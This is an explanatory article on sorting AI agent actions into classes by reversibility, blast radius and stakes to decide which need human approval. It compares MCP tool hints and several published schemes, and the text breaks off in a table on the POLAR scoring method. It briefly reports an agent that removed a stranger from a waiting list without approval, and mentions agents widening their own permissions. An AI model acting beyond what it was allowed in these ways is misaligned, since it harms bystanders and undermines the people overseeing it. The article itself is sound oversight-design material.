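# Classifying AI agent actions by reversibility, blast radius and stakes

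## What is sorted, and by which measures

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as reading files, changing a database, sending messages or moving money. Most organisations want a person to approve some of these actions but not all, so designers sort them into classes in advance and use the classes to decide how much the agent may do unattended. Most of this sorting uses three measures. Reversibility is how far someone can undo an action. Blast radius is how much the action can affect if it is wrong. Stakes are what people could lose from the action, and which people could lose it.

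### Agents, tools and tool calls

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and information technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Agents generally plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes agents by whether the language model controls the workflow. A simple chatbot does not count, because its model does not direct what happens next.

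A model by itself only produces text. It acts on the outside world through tools, functions such as "search the inbox" or "issue a refund". Many agents find their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP's *Tools* (2026), a tool has a name, usually a description, and a schema that lists the inputs it accepts. To make a tool call, the agent sends the tool's name and values for those inputs, known as arguments. Most schemes classify individual tool calls.

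The classification applies to each call rather than to the tool, because one tool can do very different things. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool that runs any valid statement in SQL, the standard language for databases. The statement could look up a customer's address or delete the whole table of customers. The tool's annotation, a fixed label for the kind of effect it has, is "destructive" whichever statement the agent sends. Google Cloud also offers a second tool with the same input fields that runs only reads and is labeled "read-only". Splitting the tool this way lets a fixed label record a distinction that would otherwise depend on the statement sent, though not every tool can be split so neatly.

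A tool call's arguments also determine where an action takes effect. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, an agent may edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a change to the agent's own configuration could alter its permissions. An argument can also be wrong even when the plan is sensible and the tool is right. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an email to the wrong recipient and a transfer to the wrong account.

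Even the full call may not be enough to judge an action's risk. Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that the risk of an email search tool depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

### An office assistant tidies up

Suppose a small accountancy firm tells its office assistant, an agent, to tidy the files of customers who have left and to inform the clients. The assistant makes five calls:

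1. It lists the files in the archive.
2. It moves one misfiled letter to the right folder.
3. It deletes a former customer's folder, which holds forty documents.
4. It finds in the old accounts that a customer overpaid by $60, and issues a refund.
5. It emails 300 clients to tell them what it has done.

Listing the files is read-only because the call reads the archive and changes nothing within a stated boundary. The boundary matters because the listing may well add a line to an access log, which most designers would leave outside the boundary.

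**Reversibility.** Moving the letter is reversible, since the assistant can move it back and leave the archive exactly as it was. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the party that acted must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. The paper also assumes that the call succeeds as requested; a malfunctioning tool is a separate problem.

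The refund is harder to classify. If the firm has standing authority to charge that customer, it can take back the $60 for a processing fee. The refund still happened, but a further action offsets it at a known, bounded cost, so the refund is compensable. If the firm has to write to the customer to ask for the money, the refund is costly to reverse, because recovery depends on another person and may take any amount of effort.

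Whether deleting the folder is reversible depends on how it is stored. If a recycle bin keeps deleted items for thirty days, the deletion is reversible only within that period (the recovery window). If the only remaining copy is in a backup that an outside supplier controls, the deletion is costly to reverse. If no copy exists and the papers cannot be recreated, it is irreversible. Some schemes also score the cases in between by cost and time.

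The emails are irreversible once the 300 clients have read them, although the firm can send a correction. IMDA draws the same contrast between an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after a mistake, and one that emails outside parties. It adds that a change may be hard to undo because of the obligations it triggers, as when an agent enters into a sale.

**Blast radius** is a term from systems engineering. Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2025) defines it as the maximum impact that a system failure might have. Engineers reduce it by dividing a system into separate cells, the way shipbuilders divide a hull into watertight compartments. In an example from *What is a cell-based architecture?*, ten cells share 100 requests, so a failure in one cell leaves 90 requests unaffected.

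The blast radius of an agent's action is the number of records, systems, people or later processes that the action can affect if it is wrong. Moving the letter affects one record. Deleting the folder affects forty documents, plus any spreadsheet that links to them. The email affects 300 people, but the same call with one address would affect only one. Compartments can limit the radius here too. If the assistant sends the emails in batches of thirty and somebody checks the replies between batches, a mistake caught in the first batch affects only thirty people.

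**Stakes** are how much would be lost if the folder should have stayed. The firm would lose nothing if the folder held duplicates, but perhaps a great deal if it held the papers for a live tax dispute, and the former customer may be the one who bears the loss. The stakes depend on circumstances that the assistant may not know and that can't be read from the tool or its arguments.

An agent's action can harm someone who had no part in the task. In August 2026 Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), published a notice about such a case. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, an agent carrying out a user's request removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The blast radius was one person, a stranger to the user.

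Reversibility, blast radius and stakes are distinct from severity, which is the size of a harm once it has occurred, and likelihood, which is the chance that it occurs. IMDA treats risk as a function of severity and likelihood. It counts reversibility and the scope of an agent's actions as factors in severity, and autonomy and task complexity as factors in likelihood. A better model may delete the wrong folder less often without making the deletion any easier to reverse.

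### Three measures that vary independently

The three measures do not always rise and fall together, even for ordinary actions, so a designer has to estimate each one.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | How much it can affect | What is usually at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typo in a private note | Yes, exactly | One note | Almost nothing |
| One routine email to one client | No | One reader | Usually little |
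| A wrong price on a shop page | The page, yes, in seconds | Thousands of buyers | The loss on every order |
| Renaming every file in an archive, with a record of the old names | Yes, exactly | Thousands of files | Some confusion |
| Deleting the only copy of a signed contract | No | One document | Possibly the whole claim |
| Freezing one customer's bank account on the day the rent is due | The freeze, yes | One customer | A missed payment, perhaps a home |

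Correcting the price restores the shop page but does not undo the orders that buyers placed in the meantime. Whether the mistake counts as reversible therefore depends on whether the designer takes "the earlier state" to include only the number on the page or also everything that followed from it. Similarly, someone can lift the freeze on the account in a minute, but that does not undo the late rent payment.

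The measures are independent only in the sense that knowing one does not determine the others. In practice they are often correlated, since a message that has reached 300 people is harder to correct than one that has reached a single person.

There is room to disagree about which measure should weigh most. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, lists consequence and reversibility as separate properties of an action. It calls reversibility the most important of all its criteria because it reduces an error to the work of undoing it. This argument is good for the misfiled letter but weaker for the frozen account, where undoing comes too late and the harm falls on someone who never agreed to bear it. Waghmare and Sufi argue more cautiously that a compensable action can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives, so reversibility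 adds to an assessment of severity and cannot replace it. Their position fits the table better, because sorting by reversibility alone could let the wrong price through and sorting by blast radius alone could let the contract through.

### What a class decides, and how it can be wrong

A class has an effect only through a gate, a check before execution that looks up the class of a call and acts on it. A gate may let the call run, let it run and have the agent notify someone, hold it until a person decides, or refuse it. Schemes map different numbers of classes to these responses, from the three tiers of AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* to the twelve of *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). Under the Model Context Protocol, a person should always be able to deny a call, but each application can choose how to involve that person.

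Gates also differ in how they reach a decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes checking rules in a fixed order. Rules that forbid an action come first and override everything else, rules that allow one come second, and any action that neither set covers goes to a human. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people and agents share tasks, has a language model decide instead. Under its written instructions, the model must require approval for any action that is irreversible or potentially harmful or impactful, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and whenever it is unsure.

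A sensible gate for the accountancy firm might let the listing and the move run, and list the move in a note at the end of the day. It would hold the email to 300 clients and the deletion, and the assistant would show the names of the forty documents before deleting them. The refund would run if it fell under a limit the firm had set beforehand, and otherwise wait. None of the five calls warrants outright refusal, but an attempt by the assistant to widen its own permissions probably would.

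When a harmful action is classed too low, it runs without review, as when an assistant deletes a folder containing tax papers. When a safe action is classed too high, the assistant interrupts someone to ask permission, even to list files. AWS's guidance warns of both errors in organisations without clear criteria, where some high-risk actions proceed without review while some low-risk ones wait for it. "Too low" and "too high" are safer terms than "under-classification" and "over-classification", because *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* uses "over-classification" for letting a dangerous action through and "under-classification" for blocking a safe one, which is the opposite of what many readers would expect.

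Putting actions in too high a class wastes minutes on needless questions and, more seriously, lets harm through. People who face too many prompts start to click "approve" by reflex, so the prompt about the folder gets the same half-second as the forty before it. Designers are still tempted to put everything high, because the harm from a class that is too low is easy to picture. Li and colleagues come close to justifying this when they contrast agents with chatbots and write that "agent actions are irreversible". That is often true of their examples, which are a deleted file, a sent email and an executed transaction, but a gate that treated every action as irreversible would stop the file listing too.

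Misclassifying an action matters only when it changes the response the action gets. If the firm asks for approval of both compensable and costly actions, it makes no practical difference which of the two the refund is. Where a designer draws the lines between responses therefore determines which mistakes are worth the effort of avoiding.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether a scheme classifies actions correctly is partly a factual question, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. Published schemes and theory show what designers think matters and whether their categories are coherent, but they cannot show that a particular deleted folder is recoverable. Payment rules, laws and safety standards are firmer evidence because they fix who may revoke what and until when, but they bind only within one payment system, country or industry, and many predate agents.

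Experiments test recovery directly. The researcher performs an action, tries to undo it, and compares the state before the action with the state after the undo. One failure refutes a claim that the action is always reversible, but a few chosen cases are weak evidence of how often undo works across all software. Large counts of labels cover hundreds of tools or many thousands of actions, but any mistakes in the labels carry over into the counts.

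In a replay, researchers take recordings of past agent runs and work out which calls a given gate would have stopped. The recording is fixed, so a replay cannot show what the agent or user would have done after a pause. Incident reports record harm that happened, often in ways nobody had thought to test, but they seldom include the number of runs without incident, which is needed to calculate a rate. Waghmare and Sufi, whose study combines several of these methods, warn against combining the different denominators into a single success rate.

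## How published schemes draw the classes

The accountancy firm can take its classes from several published schemes instead of inventing its own. These schemes have different purposes, such as telling software when to show a warning, deciding what an agent may do alone, training small models, or helping an agent change course when its user does. The different purposes explain most of the cases in which the schemes put the same action in different classes.

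### The four MCP hints

A designer who uses MCP will see its annotations first, because they come with the tools. The annotations are four yes-or-no hints that a server (the program that supplies the tools) can attach to each tool and that the client (the application that runs the agent) can read. The definitions and defaults below come from Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, and the client behaviour from a post Model Context Protocol published in March 2026.

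| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the server leaves it out | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things (when false, it only adds) | True | Show a warning |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False | Retry after a failure |
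| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does and a memory tool does not | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. If a server supplies no hints, the client should assume by default that the tool can change or destroy things, do extra damage when repeated, and reach the outside world. Many servers leave the hints out, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

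*Class ToolAnnotations*, a Model Context Protocol reference page for C# programmers, defines "read-only" more strictly. A read-only tool creates, updates and deletes no data in any system, and its only side effect is using computing resources. Taken literally, this definition would exclude the firm's file listing if the listing adds a line to an access log.

Both reference pages warn that the hints may not describe a tool faithfully, and that a client should never base decisions about tool use on hints from a server it does not trust. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. When the maintainers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the original proposal, wanted clients to ignore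 hints from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling everything a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

None of the four hints indicates whether an action can be undone. The destructive hint comes closest, but it separates deleting and overwriting from adding, and some additions cannot be undone.

### Classes based on recovery

Waghmare and Sufi classify calls by what it would take to recover from them. Their Reversibility Classes, published in November 2026, run from R0 to R4, and each has a suggested policy.

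| Class | Criterion | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes, within a declared boundary | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the party that acted can write it back, and nobody outside its control has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent state at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
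| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

R1 actions are reversible, R2 compensable, R3 costly to reverse and R4 irreversible. Under "never act alone", a person can still explicitly authorise an R4 action.

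A call with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and a call the software does not recognise gets R4. A designer can lower a class for a particular environment by recording a reason. For example, a file edit can count as R1 if the system first confirms that it has saved a copy of the file. No override can lower the class of a call that still discloses information. The software released with the classes is less prescriptive than the table. By default it asks for approval of R2, R3 and R4 calls and leaves the client's existing permissions in force for R0 and R1, so an R0 call may still wait for approval.

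The scheme classes deliberately sending content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, but a change that only triggers a notification gets the class of the change. An agent that alerts thirty clients by moving a meeting could therefore be classed as R1, although the clients learn as much as they would from an email. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

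Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, were interested in what happens when a user changes the request while the agent is already working. They use four classes:

- An idempotent action leaves the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file or fetching a web page.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse. Deleting a newly created file is an example, and so is unsetting a flag.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can leave the world in a state that is acceptable under the new request. The agent can follow an email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
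- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. The examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The phrase "acceptable under the new request" makes the compensable class depend on what the user now wants. For example, sending a correction may be enough if an email gave the wrong meeting date, but useless if the email revealed a client's debts. The term "prohibitive" also has no fixed boundary, whereas a system called POLAR uses scored tiers.

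The paper derives a limit from these definitions. If a compensable action conflicts with the new request, the agent has to carry out the compensation, and if the action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the request. A better planner or model does not help once the action has happened. The designer has to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or arrange the work so that irreversible steps come late.

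Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (number of idempotent and reversible tools) / (number of available tools)

With eight tools, six of which only read or make exactly reversible changes, ρ is 0.75. They infer that in a run of *n* actions the expected number with unavoidable costs is at least (1 − ρ)*n*, or at least a quarter of the actions here. That would follow if the agent used every tool equally often. But an agent that uses email for nine calls in ten has far more exposure than the ratio suggests, and one that never uses the two risky tools has none.

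*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme to agents that operate ordinary screens by clicking and typing as a person would. Its prototype, TaskVM, marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Standard gestures can completely undo a reversible action, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form. A compensatable action has a lasting outside effect that a further action can offset, as when a cancellation message follows a mistaken notification. Deleting account archives and completing financial settlements are irreversible.

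TaskVM uses the classes mainly to show users what a rollback can undo. When a user asks to go back, a dialog previews which steps the system can restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate. The class therefore matters after the action as well as before it. Overestimating what can be compensated does less damage here than in a gate, because the user can see the proposed remedy.

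### Classes based on effects and business functions

EffectWorld is a simulated office and online shop for training and testing small language models. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) assigns each EffectWorld tool one of four effects, and each effect implies a rule for how the agent should behave.

| Effect | Boundary | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
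| Pure | Computes from its arguments and touches no state | Working out the date of "next Friday" | Unnecessary if the value is already known |
| Read | Looks at state without changing it | Listing emails, searching products | Do not repeat without a write in between |
| Write | Changes state in a way that someone can correct later | Moving an event, changing a delivery address | Read the affected state first |
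| Destructive | Cannot be taken back, because it deletes data, reaches people or moves money | Sending an email, cancelling an order, refunding | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

The scheme separates "write" from "destructive" actions by their consequences, not their mechanism. Sending an email technically only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the sender can't undo it once recipients have read the message. The scheme has no class for compensable actions, so a refund needs confirmation even if the shop could easily recover the money.

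Each tool also has a flag for whether it is safe to repeat, and a "footprint" that lists the resources it reads and writes. The footprint lets software check some rules without a judgement from a person or another model. For example, software can replay a run and check whether the agent read a calendar event before changing it.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* has much finer classes because it follows the functions of a financial firm:

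| Class | Reversibility |
|---|---|
| A1, read or retrieve | Not applicable |
| A2, analyse or compute | Not applicable |
| A3, draft for a person | Fully reversible |
| A4, recommend or route | Fully reversible |
| A5, write internally, such as case notes | Reversible |
| A6, submit or commit internally, such as closing a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7, communicate externally | Hard to reverse |
| A8, transact within bounds, such as blocking a card | Partially reversible |
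| A9, move funds | Irreversible |
| A10, file with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11, change access or infrastructure | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12, delegate or create other agents | Amplifying |

The paper calls reversibility the organising variable, but the order of the classes also reflects consequence. Blocking a card ranks above notifying a customer, although a block is easier to undo, and "amplifying" is not a degree of reversibility. For each deployment, a firm lists the classes the agent may and may not use, and can then compare both lists with the permissions in its existing systems. When several agents work together, one may retrieve data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it, so the firm also has to classify what the group can do as a whole.

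OpenAI's 2025 guide to building agents is much looser. It advises designers to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can write, whether its actions are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger an automatic check or send the decision to a person. The guide does not define the boundaries between ratings, so two firms could follow it and rate the same refund tool differently. It does say that actions such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments should have human oversight until people have some confidence in the agent.

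Singapore's 2026 framework doesn't sort actions into ranked classes either. IMDA treats reversibility as a factor in severity and recommends human approval at certain checkpoints. One kind of checkpoint is irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. Another is high-stakes actions, so a firm can also require approval for an action that is easy to undo but could do serious harm before it is undone.

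### Eight actions in six schemes

The table below classifies the same actions under each of the six schemes that have usable boundaries. An asterisk marks a class that the scheme's own text supports for that action or a close equivalent. The other entries come from applying the scheme's definitions, and a designer could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Action | MCP hints | R0 to R4 | EffectWorld | Zhai and colleagues | A1 to A12 | TaskVM |
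|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Read-only* | R0* | Read* | Idempotent* | A1* | No class |
| Edit a file | Destructive* | R1 with a saved copy, otherwise R4* | Write | Reversible with a saved copy | A5, reversible | Reversible |
| Send an email to a client | Additive, open-world | R4* | Destructive* | Compensable* | A7, hard to reverse* | Compensatable* |
| Cancel an order | Destructive | R2 or R3 | Destructive* | Compensable | A8, partially reversible | Compensatable |
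| Issue a refund | Additive, open-world | R2 or R3 | Destructive* | Irreversible once settled | A9, irreversible | Irreversible once settled |
| Change access rights | Additive or destructive | R3* | Write | Reversible | A11, irreversible and risk-amplifying* | Reversible |
| Delete a backup | Destructive* | R4 if no other copy exists* | Destructive* | Irreversible if no other copy exists* | No clear class | Irreversible* |
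| Create a sub-agent | Additive | R3 if it receives credentials | Write | Reversible | A12, amplifying* | No class |

Reading is the easy case. TaskVM has no class for it only because there is nothing to roll back.

MCP's destructive hint and the recovery schemes rank editing and emailing in opposite orders. An edit overwrites text, so the hint should be true for an editing tool, but it can accurately be false for an email tool, which only adds a message. A client that warned only about destructive tools would interrupt the user over a corrected typo and let an email to 300 recipients go without a warning. The open-world hint would still mark the email tool as interacting with the outside world, but this helps with approvals only if the client uses that hint. The recovery schemes rank the email as harder to undo because a saved copy can restore the old text, while nothing can make the recipients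 forget the message.

Even the recovery schemes classify the email differently, from compensable to irreversible. Zhai et al. and Yang et al. accept a follow-up message as compensation, but Waghmare and Sufi do not, because the information stays disclosed. The stricter reading is safer for a gate because the designer cannot know in advance whether a correction will be enough.

The reversibility of **cancelling an order** depends on whether someone can place it again. If the item is in stock at the same price, a new order compensates for the mistake at a known cost. If the seller has to agree, or someone else has bought the last ticket, the agent cannot ensure recovery. EffectWorld requires confirmation in all these cases, in line with OpenAI's example.

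A **refund** creates a new record, which makes it additive under MCP, but it also moves money. Its recovery class varies because Waghmare and Sufi classify it by whether the firm can get the money back at a bounded cost, while the other schemes use whether the payment has settled. The accountancy firm's $60 could have settled and still be compensable.

Changes to access rights are the clearest example of actions that can be exactly undone but may still have lasting effects. An administrator can switch a permission off as easily as on, so the change is reversible under the definitions of Zhai and colleagues and of TaskVM. But someone may use the permission before it is switched off, perhaps to copy a database. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every access change in R3, however easy it is to restore, and concede that R3 mixes difficulty of recovery with a blanket rule for certain subjects. The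 financial scheme labels these changes "irreversible", which is too strong for the permission itself but fits what people may do with it.

The schemes nearly agree on **deleting a backup**, with two exceptions. The financial scheme does not list deletion among its examples, and a designer would probably have to interpret A11, the infrastructure class, broadly to cover it. The two conditional entries depend on whether another copy exists.

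The financial scheme classifies the creation of a sub-agent by what the new agent can go on to do. That seems right for a gate. Creation alone looks harmless because the sub-agent can be deleted, but deleting it does not recall the emails it has sent.

### Words with two meanings

These schemes use "idempotent" in incompatible ways. In MCP and EffectWorld, a tool is idempotent if calling it twice leaves the same state as calling it once. Cancelling an order is idempotent in this sense because a second cancellation changes nothing further, and deleting a backup usually is too. For Zhai and colleagues, an idempotent action changes nothing even the first time.

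Their formal definition contains both meanings. The text requires that the action leave the world unmodified, but the accompanying equation is

exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a)

where exec(a) is the effect of performing action *a*, and the small circle means performing one after the other. The equation describes an action that is safe to repeat, and deletion satisfies it. An action that changes nothing would need the stronger condition exec(a) ≡ id, where "id" is the operation that leaves everything as it was. The slip does not affect the paper's argument, which relies on the text. It could be costly for a programmer who copies MCP's idempotent hint into the paper's idempotent class, because the software would then treat deleting a backup as an action that never needs undoing.

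"Destructive" causes a similar confusion. In MCP it covers deleting and overwriting, while Kovalenko and Redchych use it for anything that cannot be taken back. A designer who combines the schemes has to match labels by their definitions. Waghmare and Sufi do this for trusted MCP hints. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other open-world tool becomes R4. Among the remaining closed-world tools, one that only adds becomes R1 and a destructive one becomes R3. No combination of hints yields R2, because MCP has no hint for compensation. A tool with no hints becomes R4 if the software applies MCP's defaults.

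### Proposals for new hints

By March 2026, MCP's contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. One of the two largest was a draft on trust and sensitivity by people at GitHub and OpenAI who had run into gaps while using MCP in production. The other was a "comprehensive" set for governance and user experience. The three smaller proposals would each add one hint (`unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`). Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April, counts six proposals and adds checks before a call and preferences about which model should use a tool to the agenda. Neither list has an entry named for reversibility.

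The maintainers have reasons to add new annotations slowly. One of them, Jonathan Hefner, commented on an early draft of the comprehensive set that it was not clear how a client would behave differently on seeing them. Under a test in the March post, a hint probably does not belong in the protocol if no client would act differently because of it. The post's other questions are whether a hint is useful without trust, whether it helps a client reason about tools in combination, and whether a private metadata field would be enough. A firm that runs both the server and the client can already try out a reversibility label in such a field, although other people's clients will not understand it.

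The post also distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. If safety depends on the label being true, the maintainers want the guarantee to come from access controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Among users, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large organisations want more labels than MCP has.

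A reversibility hint would easily pass Hefner's test, since a client could let a move to the trash run and hold a permanent deletion for approval. Trust is a bigger problem, because a false "reversible" would remove the prompt that might have saved the file. Like the existing hints, it also wouldn't change with the arguments and settings of a particular call.

The charter's open questions include labels that can change from one call to the next. The interest group behind it can only make recommendations. MCP's July 2026 revision removed sessions and reworked much of the protocol, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records no change to the four hints.

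## Degrees of reversibility by cost, time and outside help

A yes-or-no label for reversibility would put two very different deletions in the same class. The assistant might be able to undo one for free at any time during the month, and the other only within the hour, for a fee, and if a supplier agrees. Theorists in planning, databases and economics have ways to describe the difference.

### Restoring the earlier state

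Automated planning is the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions. Planners describe a state of the world as the set of facts that are true in it. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and it adds some facts and deletes others. Taking action *a* in state *s* gives the new state

a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) and add(a) are the facts that the action deletes and adds. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action uniformly reversible over a set of states S if a single sequence of further actions π leads back from every state in S where the action can run:

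π[a[s]] = s

The sequence π is a reverse plan. For the accountancy firm's misfiled letter, the reverse plan is one move back to the old folder.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on which states S contains. Suppose the assistant marks a client's file as closed. Removing the mark restores the earlier state if the file was open, but if a colleague had already closed it, removing the mark wrongly leaves it open. Zhai and colleagues' example of a reversible action, setting a flag, also relies on the unstated assumption that the flag was not already set.

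One reverse plan can work from every possible state only if the action's preconditions check everything the action changes. Otherwise, different earlier states can lead to the same later state, and nobody can tell from the later state which one to restore. Overwriting a document is a common example. A saved copy helps because it keeps the information that the overwrite destroys.

Even in these simplified models, finding out whether an action is reversible can be hard. Faber and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for reverse plans of limited length, so no known method is fast in every case. Real tools rarely come with a full list of the facts they change, so designers usually have to declare a reverse plan and test it.

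"Exact" restoration also covers only the facts someone chose to list. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way. Moving the letter back doesn't undo the afternoon it spent in the wrong folder, but most designers would leave that afternoon out of the state.

Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration make this choice less arbitrary. One condition is that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The basic planning model leaves this out, since a client's memory is not one of its listed facts. An audit log can hold a full record of the earlier state, as Waghmare and Sufi observe, but the agent may lack the authority to restore it, and outsiders may already have seen the change.

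### Compensating for an action

Exact restoration can be the wrong aim when other people use the same data. Database researchers met this problem in the 1980s with jobs that ran for hours. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail, and to guarantee this the system usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long job into short transactions T₁ to Tₙ and giving each one a compensating transaction C that can offset it later. The system then guarantees that either the whole job runs or, if it stops after step *j*, this sequence does:

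T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating transaction reverses the effect of the original step without necessarily restoring the earlier state. For example, suppose a flight has 40 reservations when an agent books a seat, and four other customers then book seats, bringing the total to 45. Resetting the count to 40 would also erase the other four customers' reservations, so the compensating transaction subtracts one, leaving 44.

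Compensation can go wrong too. arc42's *Saga pattern*, a reference page for software architects, warns that compensating actions can fail, and that a charge that seemed to time out can go through after the refund. Like Zhai and colleagues, it recommends leaving irreversible steps, such as emails and payouts, until late in a job.

Garcia-Molina and Salem's guarantee covers jobs that stop partway, so it requires no compensation for the final step. Putting the email to 300 clients last means it will not have been sent if an earlier step fails. But an agent can complete every step without error and still have done the wrong thing, and then the final step needs a remedy too.

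### Cost, recovery window and cooperation

In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2025) began with three categories for actions in phone apps: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside intervention. After workshops with 12 experts, they concluded that reversibility was far more complex. A messaging app may let the sender retract a message for only two minutes, an order is easier to cancel before it ships, and a reversed action may leave confirmation emails behind. Most of these complications concern what reversal costs, how long it remains possible, and whose cooperation it needs.

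**Cost.** *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) examines whether an agent can reverse an action within a budget *k*. In the paper's example, a shopping agent places an order and then has to get back to having the item in its cart. Every step costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Before shipping, the agent can cancel, search for the item again and add it to the cart, for a total of 3. After shipping, the total is 12.

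Those are the best cases. The item may become unavailable just before the agent adds it to the cart, so the agent has to search again. If it keeps trying and each attempt has some chance of success, it will eventually succeed, but the total cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues therefore separate the lowest possible cost of recovery from the worst case, and suggest that an agent may need human approval when the worst case has no acceptable limit.

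They tested this on standard planning problems with 1,871 actions and found a possible way to reverse 900 of them. Of these, 383 had a finite worst-case cost, while 506 had guaranteed recovery but no limit on the cost. The figure of 506 is a poor guide to other software, because 504 of those actions came from a single problem domain and a wider search might have found lower-cost routes.

Much of the cost in the shopping example comes from requiring the agent to restore the exact earlier state. A user who only wants to undo the purchase does not need the item back in the cart, so the agent can stop after cancelling the order at a cost of 1 or returning the item at a cost of 10, which avoids the endless loop.

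**Recovery window.** Suppose that a wrong action costs the firm $1,000 if it stands and $20 to reverse. The firm can reverse it for *w* hours. Suppose also that the time until someone notices the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of *m* hours, so an unnoticed error is as likely to come to light in the next hour as it was in any earlier one. The chance that the window closes first is e^(−w/m), and the expected cost of an error is

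20 + 980 × e^(−w/m)

If errors take six hours on average to come to light, the results are:

| Recovery window | Chance of noticing too late | Expected cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 85% | $850 |
| 6 hours | 37% | $381 |
| 15 hours | 8% | $100 |
| 24 hours | 2% | $38 |

The same $20 undo is worth a great deal with a one-day window and very little with a one-hour window. The window *w* and the average delay *m* in noticing an error affect the expected cost only through their ratio, so a firm that can't lengthen the window can get the same benefit by looking for errors sooner. With a one-hour window and an average delay of 15 minutes, the expected cost is again $38.

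These figures also help in deciding whether a gate is worthwhile. If one action in a hundred is wrong, errors cost an average of about $0.38 per action with the 24-hour window and $8.50 with the one-hour window. A review that costs $2 per action and catches every error would pay for itself only with the one-hour window.

The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption and could be badly wrong. If people notice half of all errors within minutes and the other half when they check the accounts at the end of the month, the expected cost with a 24-hour window is $510. Payment rules set the window for many money transfers, but the delay in noticing errors depends on the firm.

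The expected cost of $38 with a 24-hour window assumes that the firm can reverse the action alone. If a supplier has to agree and refuses one request in ten, the expected cost rises to about $134. If the supplier always agrees but needs six hours to act, the firm has only 18 hours to notice the error, and the expected cost is $69.

### How POLAR scores a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns degrees of reversibility into a working gate. Someone who knows the tools first uses five relations to record how each state-changing tool can be undone. Each entry has a weight *w* of up to 1 that expresses confidence in it.

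| Relation | Meaning | Score | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes the action | *w* | None |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the bags on a reservation |
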